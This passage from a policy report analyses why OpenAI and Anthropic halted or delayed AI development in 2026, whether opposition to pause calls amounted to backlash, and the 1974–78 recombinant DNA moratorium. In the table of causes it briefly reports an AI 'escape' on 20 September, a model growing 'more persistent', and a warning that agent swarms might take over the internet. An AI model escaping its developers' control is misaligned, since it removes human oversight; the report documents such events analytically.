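New capabilities are a stronger candidate explanation for the delay. On 5 November, METR published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The delay would also fit the narrower February promise if Anthropic's leaders thought the company was ahead and the risk was significant. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) described the company's steps as voluntary.

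The same essay points to expected regulation. It sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI, including speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and Amodei called Anthropic's actions "a demonstration of our belief in these principles". He announced the delay shortly before the balance of power in Washington was due to change. A company that has already adopted a rule may find it easier to persuade legislators to impose it on competitors. The timing therefore suited Anthropic, though this does not make its safety reasons insincere.

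Anthropic's share sale makes its motive for the delay harder to judge. The company joined the stock market on 19 November after raising $81 billion, and announced the delay 11 days later. Outsiders can't tell from those dates whether it decided on the delay before or after the sale. If the evaluators or the company published the decision date, researchers could at least check whether it came before METR's estimate.

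The table compares the evidence for each possible cause of the three halts.

| Possible cause | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | OpenAI cited the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI cited the escape of 20 September | Amodei denies that a specific incident prompted it |
| New capabilities | OpenAI cited Astra's possible hacking abilities | GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent | METR's estimate and Anthropic's own threshold came weeks earlier |
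| Staff pressure | Employees' statement, which OpenAI helped to word | Researchers objected to releasing GPT-6.1 Astra | Employees' statement and Coxon's departure |
| Competition | A reason to keep going | A reason to keep going | Anthropic's lead made a delay cheaper |
| Expected regulation | Lawmakers were preparing a kill-switch bill | White House meeting the day after the release delay | Amodei proposed a law in the same essay |
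| Public calls for a pause | Not among the stated reasons | Not among the stated reasons | Amodei rejects a pause |

Neither company cited a public call for a pause as a reason for any of these halts. Amodei's September essay mentions a pause and links to the 2023 letter, but only to explain why he had disagreed. In November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He also cites the employees' statement, from which he took the name of his plan, but he had signed it himself and its organisers had not asked for a pause.

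*Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a policy paper, is the OpenAI document that comes closest to addressing the calls for a pause. It commits the company to "supporting broad calls for action" but does not name those calls. The action it describes is regulation, better cyber defence and joint pacing of AI development by companies and governments.

Company documents don't mention the calls for a pause, but this is only modest evidence that the calls had no influence. Executives have little reason to credit critics, and a public statement about a security failure will naturally focus on the failure. However, the stated causes explain both of OpenAI's halts so well that little is left to attribute to petitions. The calls more likely affected how the companies described their decisions, and perhaps how much criticism they expected if they carried on.

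### Did development slow?

The best available evidence on pace is METR's estimate, based on Anthropic's internal data, that the company's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, so progress on vaguer work may have sped up less.

The estimate shows that Anthropic had not slowed down in any ordinary sense by the month after Amodei's first essay. It cannot measure the effect of the November delay, which came later. It is also consistent with his statement that progress would "still seem fast". If Anthropic's models improved at twice the earlier rate for a year, apart from six weeks with no improvement, they would still improve about 1.8 times as much as in a year at the earlier rate.

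- Without the delay, 52 weeks would bring as much progress as 104 weeks at the earlier rate.
- With the delay, the remaining 46 weeks would bring as much as 92 weeks at the earlier rate.
- Anthropic would make about 12% less progress than it would have without the delay, but 77% more than in a year at the earlier rate.

The 12% would be the effect of the delay, and the 77% is what a simple comparison with the past would show. Even 12% is too high, because progress would not stop during the six weeks. Anthropic can keep improving existing models and prepare the next training run so that it goes faster. But moving more than 100 specialists to safety work could also slow later models, and nobody outside Anthropic can calculate by how much without knowing how many people remained.

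The waiting period probably matters even less at its current length. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every 13 weeks, it would be unable to use the latest one for capabilities research for two of those weeks, about 15% of the time. Its researchers could still use the previous model. They may have needed some of those two weeks for testing anyway, in which case the rule would hardly change what the company does.

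Evidence from OpenAI points the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. OpenAI also said it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, of having a model that could work as an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It did so in a summer when it had paused some of its training. The workday figure shows that OpenAI was automating its research quickly, but not how much faster its models improved, because it measures effort rather than results and some of that effort may have been useless.

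Neither company has committed to a general slowdown. On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence should surpass people but calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures grew. Companies would need to agree on how to measure the limits before anyone could enforce them. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman had explained to his staff three proposals the industry was discussing, and that he expected it to be difficult to get every frontier company to agree.

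Embedded evaluators could make a change in pace easier to detect. If METR repeated its estimate every few months with the same tasks and method, researchers could compare the pace before and after each delay, and similar estimates for OpenAI would add a second company for comparison. A slower rate in 2027 could still reflect a shortage of computing power or harder research problems rather than deliberate restraint, so the evaluators would also need records of which training runs a company had planned and which it had postponed.

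## Backlash against the calls

A call for a pause can provoke opposition that makes its aims harder to achieve, and critics of the 2023 letter warned of this from the first week. But AI companies and their investors had their own reasons to fight regulation, so much of the opposition since 2023 would have existed without the letter.

### A test for backlash

Opposition counts as backlash here only if it meets three conditions:

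- Opponents name the call or the people who supported it.
- Ordinary lobbying would not have produced the same opposition. One guide is what the opponents were doing before the call. Another is how other industries behave when they face regulation but no call for a pause.
- The opposition leaves the call's aim further away than it was before.

The third condition requires an aim that can become less likely. Companies were not about to pause in March 2023, so a pause could hardly become less likely. The letter's smaller requests, such as audits and liability, could, and so could cooperation between companies. The letter, reprinted in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), includes OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers should at some point agree to limit the growth of computing power used for new models. The signatories replied, "That point is now."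 Such an agreement would become less likely if companies were less willing or less able to make one.

The first condition will miss opponents who react to a call without mentioning it. Applying it to the events of 2026 also requires care, because critics then attacked Dario Amodei and other executives who wanted slower progress but not a pause. Those attacks are evidence about appeals for slower progress, and only indirectly about the failed calls for a pause.

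### The first critics

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the risks of large language models. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter presented questionable ideas as given and served the interests of the Future of Life Institute's supporters. In her view, only privileged people could afford to ignore present harms. Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who wrote the paper with her, also objected to the letter on Twitter, and on 31 March the paper's authors issued a formal response.

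These critics named the letter, and they were academics and researchers with no lobbying campaign to run, so their reply meets the first two conditions. It fails the third because Gebru and Bender had long wanted stricter rules for AI companies and objected to the letter's priorities. The dispute could plausibly have caused a lasting split between people worried about present harms and people worried about catastrophe, which would have weakened both groups' influence on legislators. But any such split did not stop digital rights, labour and racial justice groups, whose concerns are close to Mitchell's, from issuing their own call for a global moratorium in September 2026.

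Max Tegmark replied in 2023 that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously. He also said that citing researchers' work did not imply that they endorsed the letter.

Critics in the industry also referred to the letter by name. Andrew Ng and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued against the pause in a joint online broadcast in April 2023. LeCun had a particular grievance because his name had appeared among the signatures without his agreement. Their rebuttals were the kind of disagreement any proposal attracts. The large companies had shown no sign of pausing beforehand, and there is no known record of any of them dropping a safety measure because of the argument.

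In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths that the technology could have prevented, and he listed "existential risk" among the ideas he regarded as enemies. The manifesto does not name the letter. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to develop as fast as possible, set out their principles in 2022, before the letter, but the letter may have given the movement an opponent to rally against. Weekly counts of the movement's posts and followers through the spring of 2023 could test this, but none seem to exist.

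### Leading the Future

Andreessen later put money behind similar views through Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the group at its launch in August 2025 as part of a $100 million push against tougher AI laws and the lawmakers behind them. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

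The committee spent its money against legislators who wrote AI laws, and its biggest fight was not about a pause. In June 2026 it spent more than $8.1 million to defeat Alex Bores in a Democratic primary for a New York seat in Congress. Bores had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier model safety. Because the committee was set up to stop such laws, it would probably have opposed him even if nobody had called for a pause.

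The cryptocurrency industry built a very similar committee without any pause letter to react to. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, claimed credit for the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Technology investors therefore spend heavily against unfriendly politicians when they expect regulation, which is strong evidence that Leading the Future fails the second condition.

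Its results were also poor. Bores lost, but to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, but she lost to a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". The network ended the election season with just over $20 million left. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

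But election results can mislead in both directions. Most Republicans backed by either side of the AI spending fight lost their close races, so the national swing to the Democrats may explain those losses better than AI does. A committee that backs safe candidates can also have a high win rate without having much influence. White found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats.

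The larger uncertainty is how often the threat of campaign spending deters legislators. White argues that much of the crypto committees' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If a state legislator dropped an AI bill for fear of an $8 million campaign, election results would not show it. Interviews with legislators, or a comparison of bills drafted and bills introduced before and after August 2025, could show how often this happens.

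The spending also drew opposition. Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards and spent about $15 million to support Bores, nearly twice what Leading the Future spent against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by late October, AI super PACs were changing tactics because voters in both parties had turned against them.

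### Attempts to bar state AI laws

A law that stops states from regulating AI would directly damage the letter's smaller aims, since states can require audits or impose liability when Congress does not. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI helped push for the ban, according to *Silicon Valley is pouring millions into pro-AI PACs to sway midterms*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

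In November 2025 Republican lawmakers were again circulating language that would block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. The privacy group EPIC has since contested every federal attempt to override them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

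In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. It would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

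These efforts do not meet the first two conditions. Their supporters usually argue that a patchwork of state rules slows companies down and helps China, and businesses in many industries prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. Nobody has produced a memo or speech that traces the bar on state rules to a call for a pause.

The record on the third condition is mixed. The 2025 bar would have blocked state rules without replacing them with federal safety rules. The 2026 draft was shorter and included compulsory audits of the leading companies, which the 2023 signatories had asked for. Overriding state laws seems to have required greater concessions than it had a year earlier. After the midterms, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the differing state laws to remain but thought that a federal standard and tougher oversight might follow.

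### The attacks on Amodei

In August 2026 Amodei quarrelled publicly with the investor Gavin Baker and with David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) traces the dispute to a podcast on which Baker repeated a claim that Amodei expected Anthropic to become perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that he had said it. Baker also blamed Amodei for the public's dislike of AI, which was feeding opposition to data centres.

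Sacks repeated an older accusation that Anthropic was seeking regulatory capture, using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. In an October column, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, Doescher (2026) similarly argued that the company needed to keep its place in a market of very few firms.

Amodei replied that Anthropic tried to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and favour smaller ones, for instance by exempting firms below a certain revenue or training budget. A researcher could test this claim by listing the bills Anthropic supported and checking which companies each would cover. Amodei also denied that warnings had caused the public's distrust, and said that companies had yet to deliver the benefits they promised.

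His essay on slowing down cannot explain the August quarrel, because the quarrel took place about a month earlier and Sacks was repeating himself. The essay could explain the reaction in September. Two days after it, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he had also called the people asking for a slowdown a negative force. Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026).

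The following week a memo circulated in the White House that called Amodei a builder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with charitable money and whose members include many people worried about AI. The memo accused the movement of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a political adviser to Trump, not a member of the White House staff, wrote the memo. Amodei denies belonging to the movement, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

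This candidate comes closest to backlash. Trump and his allies named people who had asked for a slower pace, and the essay very likely provoked the posts, given their timing. Yet Trump had opposed AI regulation since he returned to office, and his administration had already fought with Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its models. Months before the essay, officials had advised against a meeting with the president because Amodei was "a little too weird".

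The essay would have set back its aim if it made AI safety a partisan issue. Republicans have largely taken the same position as Trump, but the evidence that they changed their views because of the essay is weak. Better evidence would be Republican legislators who backed an AI safety measure before 12 September and withdrew their support afterwards, citing Trump's posts or Amodei.

### The antitrust suit

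On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat the employees' July statement as an early step in the alleged agreement, but date most of it to 12 September, when rival executives publicly endorsed Amodei's essay.

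The suit cites the appeals directly, and ordinary lobbying would not have led to it, because the plaintiffs are suing over the endorsements. It therefore meets the first two conditions as a reaction to pacing. The plaintiffs are unusual opponents because they accept that a company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies controlled safety through private agreements.

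Whether the suit makes the aim harder to achieve depends on what the companies do next. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, whereas Altman said they need not wait for one. If a company refused a joint safety measure and gave the suit as its reason, that would be good evidence of harm. So far, companies have decided on halts and delays individually, which the plaintiffs do not oppose.

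The 2023 letter asked companies to pause together, and a private agreement to do so would have faced the same antitrust objection raised in the suit. That objection would not apply to a government moratorium, so the suit may push campaigners towards legislation. Legislators may also be unwilling to help the companies cooperate. Senator Josh Hawley said at a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give them an antitrust exemption.

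None of the candidates in the table meets all three conditions.

| Candidate | Names the call or its supporters? | More than ordinary lobbying? | Leaves the aim further away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers, March 2023 | Yes | Yes | No sign of it |
| Industry rebuttals, spring 2023 | Yes | Partly | No sign of it |
| Andreessen's manifesto and accelerationism | No | Unclear | Nobody has measured it |
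| Leading the Future | No | No | Few wins, but it may deter legislators |
| Bars on state AI laws | No | No | Yes if enacted alone; mixed if paired with audits |
| Baker and Sacks, August 2026 | Names Amodei, who opposed a pause | Partly | No sign of it |
| Trump and his allies, September 2026 | Names supporters of pacing | Partly | Possible, if Republicans changed position |
| Antitrust suit, September 2026 | Names appeals for pacing | Yes | Depends on the case and on the companies |

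### Crying wolf

Critics also predicted that campaigners would lose credibility when no disaster followed. The 2023 letter is a poor test of this because it gave no date for a disaster. Its signatories asked whether people should take certain risks, and heeding a warning may prevent the harm. That no catastrophe had occurred by 2026 is therefore weak evidence that they were wrong, though some people may treat it as strong evidence.

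Amodei held the early calls against the people who made them, but he went on to ask for a slowdown himself, so the calls did not stop him from taking later evidence seriously. The polls fit either view. Americans' concern about extinction fell after April 2023 and rose again by mid-2025, and no survey seems to have asked whether people who remembered the letter trusted later warnings less.

The letter's launch caused the documented damage to its credibility. Some signatures were fake, including one in the name of China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began verifying each new signatory. Critics also pointed out that the institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was the Musk Foundation, which gave about €3.5 million.

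Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the internet in 6 to 12 months is a better test, because that window runs from March to September 2027. Researchers could ask people now how far they trust such warnings, and ask them again when the window closes. They would need to decide in advance what evidence, short of an actual takeover, would show that AI agents had this capability.

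### Did the letter speed up the race?

One version of the claim that calls for a pause make companies race harder is that a pause would help whoever is behind. spinellis.gr's *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, a blog post from the week the letter appeared, argued that the limit was set at the level of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-4, and would give other companies, including some signatories' employers, time to catch up. The argument is reasonable, but it concerns a pause that never happened, so it cannot explain any racing since.

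In the second version, the call itself prompts companies to move faster. The usual example is Musk, who signed the letter and then announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023, during the six-month pause he had called for. But he had registered the company in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date printed on the letter, so the letter cannot have given him the idea. The dates raise doubts about why he signed. Tegmark replied to such doubts in 2023 that Musk had no part in drafting the letter, but this addresses the organisers' motives rather than Musk's.

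AI companies sped up after the 2023 letter, as Anthony Aguirre has conceded, but they had already been racing to release chatbots for weeks, and that trend is enough to explain the acceleration. The letter added to it only if a company brought work forward because it feared a pause. An internal email ordering a training run to start before governments could act would be strong evidence of this, but no such document is public, so the claim that the letter made companies race rests on assertion. A bill that seemed likely to pass would carry a greater risk of speeding companies up, because they would have a real deadline to beat.

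### Militant protest

The last predicted harm is that the public will associate calls for a pause with people who break the law or threaten violence. Stop AI, a group formed in 2024, wants a ban on artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most tasks. Police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

In late 2025, a co-founder of Stop AI punched one of its leaders during a disagreement about the organisation, according to the leader. The group expelled the co-founder, who disappeared days later. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing in July 2026.

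In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the inflammatory language of "doomers". Sacks had separately blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's low opinion of AI. Both men had a stake in the argument, Lehane as an OpenAI executive and Sacks as founder of his own AI super PAC. What the attacker had read and believed, which is a matter for the criminal case, would be better evidence than either man's view.

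Even a proven link between a campaigner and an attack would not show that campaigns for a pause had lost support. No one seems to have surveyed people with the same questions before and after the lockdown or the attack on Altman's home. In the experiments on radical flanks, radical groups lost support, but their effect on moderate groups varied. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, while the 2023 letter proposed a six-month pause. How much Stop AI's conduct harms other campaigners probably depends on whether people can tell the groups apart. Researchers could describe the lockdown to only some participants in an experiment, then ask all of them what they think of a pause and who they believe is calling for one.

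## Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1978

No company or government has adopted a call to pause AI, so researchers can study what follows a successful call only in other fields. The earliest case is in molecular biology. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to cut DNA from different organisms and join the pieces into one molecule, called recombinant DNA. A bacterium that takes up such a molecule copies it every time it divides, so researchers can make many copies of a chosen gene.

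In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone some recombinant DNA experiments, and their colleagues did. Others then demanded a longer stop or strict federal laws and got neither, though one American city imposed a temporary halt. Successful and failed calls to restrict the same technology therefore came within three years of each other.

### A request from the people doing the experiments

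In 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford University biochemist Paul Berg, was planning to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object, and Berg and Mertz shelved the experiment. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) recounts how their restraint left room for Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who cloned genes without using tumour viruses and became the technique's legal inventors.

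Boyer described the first results in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. The participants voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences that they were worried, and Singer and Soll (1973) asked on their behalf for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines "should that seem necessary". They did not ask anyone to stop work, although the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* traces the moratorium to the conference.

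The Academy turned to Berg, whose committee went further. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter published on 26 July, made four requests:

- Scientists throughout the world should defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.
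- Researchers should think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA.
- The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, should set up a committee to assess the hazards and write guidelines.
- Scientists should hold an international meeting early the next year.

The eleven signatories, who included Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The deferral was to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to contain them. Most researchers could tell whether a planned experiment belonged to either type, whereas it was hard for anyone to tell whether a planned AI system would be "more powerful than GPT-4", the threshold in the 2023 letter. Even so, the journal Nature dropped a word when it printed the text, and the British bacteriologist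 Ephraim Anderson thought the committee had banned his long-standing research.

### Did scientists comply?

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this claim rests on scientists' own reports and the absence of known violations.

There is better evidence that the letter changed what particular people did. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes a 16-page memorandum that Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent to the signatories a month after the letter came out. Curtiss, who had not signed, pledged to cease experiments of the first type that he "was currently engaged in". His pledge is close to conclusive evidence that the letter influenced him, since he named the request and the work was already under way.

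Berg's recollections suggest that others would have gone ahead with the experiments if there had been no letter. After Boyer and Cohen simplified the technique, scientists kept telephoning Berg for materials, and some described what he called "some kind of horror experiment". *An Absolute Good?* (Distillations, 2025) reports that many had not thought about the risks at all. Berg had reason to remember the danger as serious, but his account of the calls is consistent with how fast the field was moving.

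The pause covered only the two types of experiment, so it was also narrower than the phrase "moratorium on recombinant DNA" suggests. It did not stop commercial preparations. Yi notes that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and that Berg knew of the plan. The application did not violate the pause, but it shows that researchers could defer experiments without giving up claims to the profits.

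### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose about 150 participants, most of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until it was over. By the time of the meeting, the main question was how to resume the experiments safely, and few participants wanted to ask whether anyone should do them at all.

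One answer was biological containment, which meant using bacteria or viruses so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. The participants were slow to agree on the rest. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained who might have to pay if an accident hurt someone, and Berg later recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience". The organisers wrote a statement overnight. The next morning a large majority agreed that scientists should resume work with safeguards but still not do some experiments. Four or five people voted against the final statement, among them Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter.

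The deferral had lasted seven months. The day after the meeting ended, a new NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal funding. The NIH published full guidelines on 23 June 1976. Its director at the time, Donald Fredrickson, later wrote the history quoted above.

The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment a level of physical containment and a level of biological containment. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, through P3, a laboratory kept at lower air pressure than its surroundings, to P4, with airlocks and showers. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, researchers had to use bacteria of which, on average, only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines also forbade some experiments, as *Pathogen Security* notes. The NIH could withdraw funding from anyone who ignored the guidelines.

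Within two years, Berg's committee had obtained the deferral, the meeting, the NIH committee and the guidelines. It is harder to check whether scientists weighed the other animal experiments as carefully as Berg's committee had asked.

### Demands for a longer stop

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists that grew out of the antiwar movement, wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. In an open letter to the Asilomar participants, the group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely on their own. Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, helped write the letter. Participants received copies on the third morning but did not formally discuss it.

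The group's Boston chapter asked for more the following year. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) called for an immediate national moratorium on all work that combined genes from organisms not known to exchange them naturally. The moratorium would have covered industry, universities and biological warfare research, and would have lasted until the country had democratic procedures for deciding on the research, a new assessment of the risks, and alternative techniques that did not create new microorganisms.

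No national authority adopted this proposal. The group's demand was broader than Berg's, set conditions for ending the stop that were harder to meet, and came after the NIH had issued rules for researchers. Any of these differences could explain the failure, so the comparison does not show which mattered most.

### The halt in Cambridge

Local campaigners had more success. In 1976 Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, and a weekly newspaper ran a cover story in June. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, a longtime opponent of the university, called public hearings. The first took place on the day the NIH published its guidelines.

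Cambridge Day (2026) reports that councillor Saundra Graham took the scientists' willingness to bring their dispute to politicians as a sign of deep division. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write local rules for companies, recalled that people also saw the scientists' restraint as an admission of guilt. By his account, a voluntary pause made a mandatory one easier to demand.

According to *From Controversy to Cure*, Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium. On 7 July the council voted 5 to 4 for three months, which it later extended by another three, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city, but Science for the People complained at the time that the moratorium covered only P3 and P4 experiments and left current research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of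 Technology (MIT) untouched. Science for the People's account is more likely, because the City of Cambridge told its review board to examine research at the P3 level.

The city appointed nine residents to that board, including a doctor, a nurse and the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky. They heard more than 100 hours of testimony and recommended that work go ahead under rules somewhat stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council adopted the rules unanimously, according to The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay*. Vellucci voted for them after his proposal for a complete ban failed.

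The ordinance banned P4 work and hindered scientists' research. David Baltimore of MIT, who had signed the 1974 letter, complained that it prevented experiments the NIH allowed. Some of the regulated work moved elsewhere. Harvard researchers borrowed laboratory space until their own P3 rooms were ready, and the chemist Walter Gilbert did some of his gene cloning in Britain.

The Cambridge ordinance outlasted the national debate over recombinant DNA. When the biotechnology company Biogen looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives favoured Cambridge because "the battle […] has been fought" there, while neighbouring towns might still pass new rules. Scheffler counts 90 communities in the Boston area with their own recombinant DNA rules by 2024. He argues that predictable local rules helped the industry grow, though the nearby universities would have attracted companies anyway.

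### The bills of 1977 and the scientists who fought them

Newspapers had largely ignored the subject before Asilomar. Afterwards they ran scare headlines, according to Time's *Doomsday* (1977), and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings within two months. He complained that the scientists at Asilomar had been making public policy "in private". In 1975 he co-sponsored a bill, described in *Germ line gene editing*, to create a commission to study scientific breakthroughs, but it failed.

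By 1977 several members of Congress wanted binding rules. None of the main bills asked for a moratorium, so they were not strictly failed calls for a pause, but they show how far the demand for control had grown. Kennedy proposed an 11-member national commission, mostly of non-biologists, to license laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported fines of up to $10,000 a day. A milder House bill, which the congressional aide Burke Zimmerman explained in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, would have extended the NIH's safety requirements to every public and private laboratory for two years. Counts of the bills range from 12 to 16, and Congress passed none of them.

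Many scientists had urged Congress to set uniform national rules, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, partly because they feared a patchwork of local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes how Harvard lobbied for a clause overriding local rules and withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the language on federal standards. But scientists fought the Kennedy bill because it would have given outsiders power over their research.

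Some of the most active opponents of legislation had first raised the alarm. Sullivan reported in *Legislative the Laboratories* in 1977 that new findings had convinced a number of them that the work could be safe. Berg told Congress that controlling the content of research would discourage young scientists, and wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous". When a television interviewer asked whether he regretted speaking out, he replied that it had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would do a second time.

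*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* reports that Watson called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and campaigned against any legislation. He had signed the letter calling for the moratorium but had begun to regret it before the Asilomar conference, so the headlines and bills of 1977 cannot explain his change of mind.

In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which he never published, citing more than 250 studies done without any sign of harm. Kennedy had dropped his own bill after scientists opposed it, and the legislative effort faded. At the end of the year the NIH relaxed its guidelines, especially for *E. coli*.

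| Outcome | Berg's letter (adopted) | Cambridge halt (adopted) | Longer national stop (failed) | Federal bills (failed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Little press interest until Asilomar, then alarm | National coverage | Scientists at Asilomar read the demand but did not debate it | National debate in 1977 |
| Hearings | Senate, from spring 1975 | City council, June and July 1976 | None on the proposal itself | House and Senate |
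| Laboratory rules | NIH guidelines, 1976 | City ordinance, 1977 | None | None |
| Backlash | Some signatories regretted it | Some research moved; Harvard sought a federal override | Scientists campaigned to keep working | Scientists' lobbying helped to defeat them |

The opposition to the bills is not clear evidence of backlash against the 1974 letter. Berg's committee had never asked for a law, and the guidelines it had asked for stayed in place. By the test this report applied earlier to AI, the lobbying set back the people who wanted legislation rather than the committee. Such lobbying is also ordinary for any profession facing licences and fines.

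### Why the first request worked

Berg's committee asked a small field to stop work that its own members wanted to do. The signatories included Boyer and Cohen, who had invented the method, and the heads of some of the laboratories most likely to use it. The people who could have defied the request met at the same conferences and reviewed one another's papers. Most could also be confident that rivals would wait, since the next meeting was only months away.

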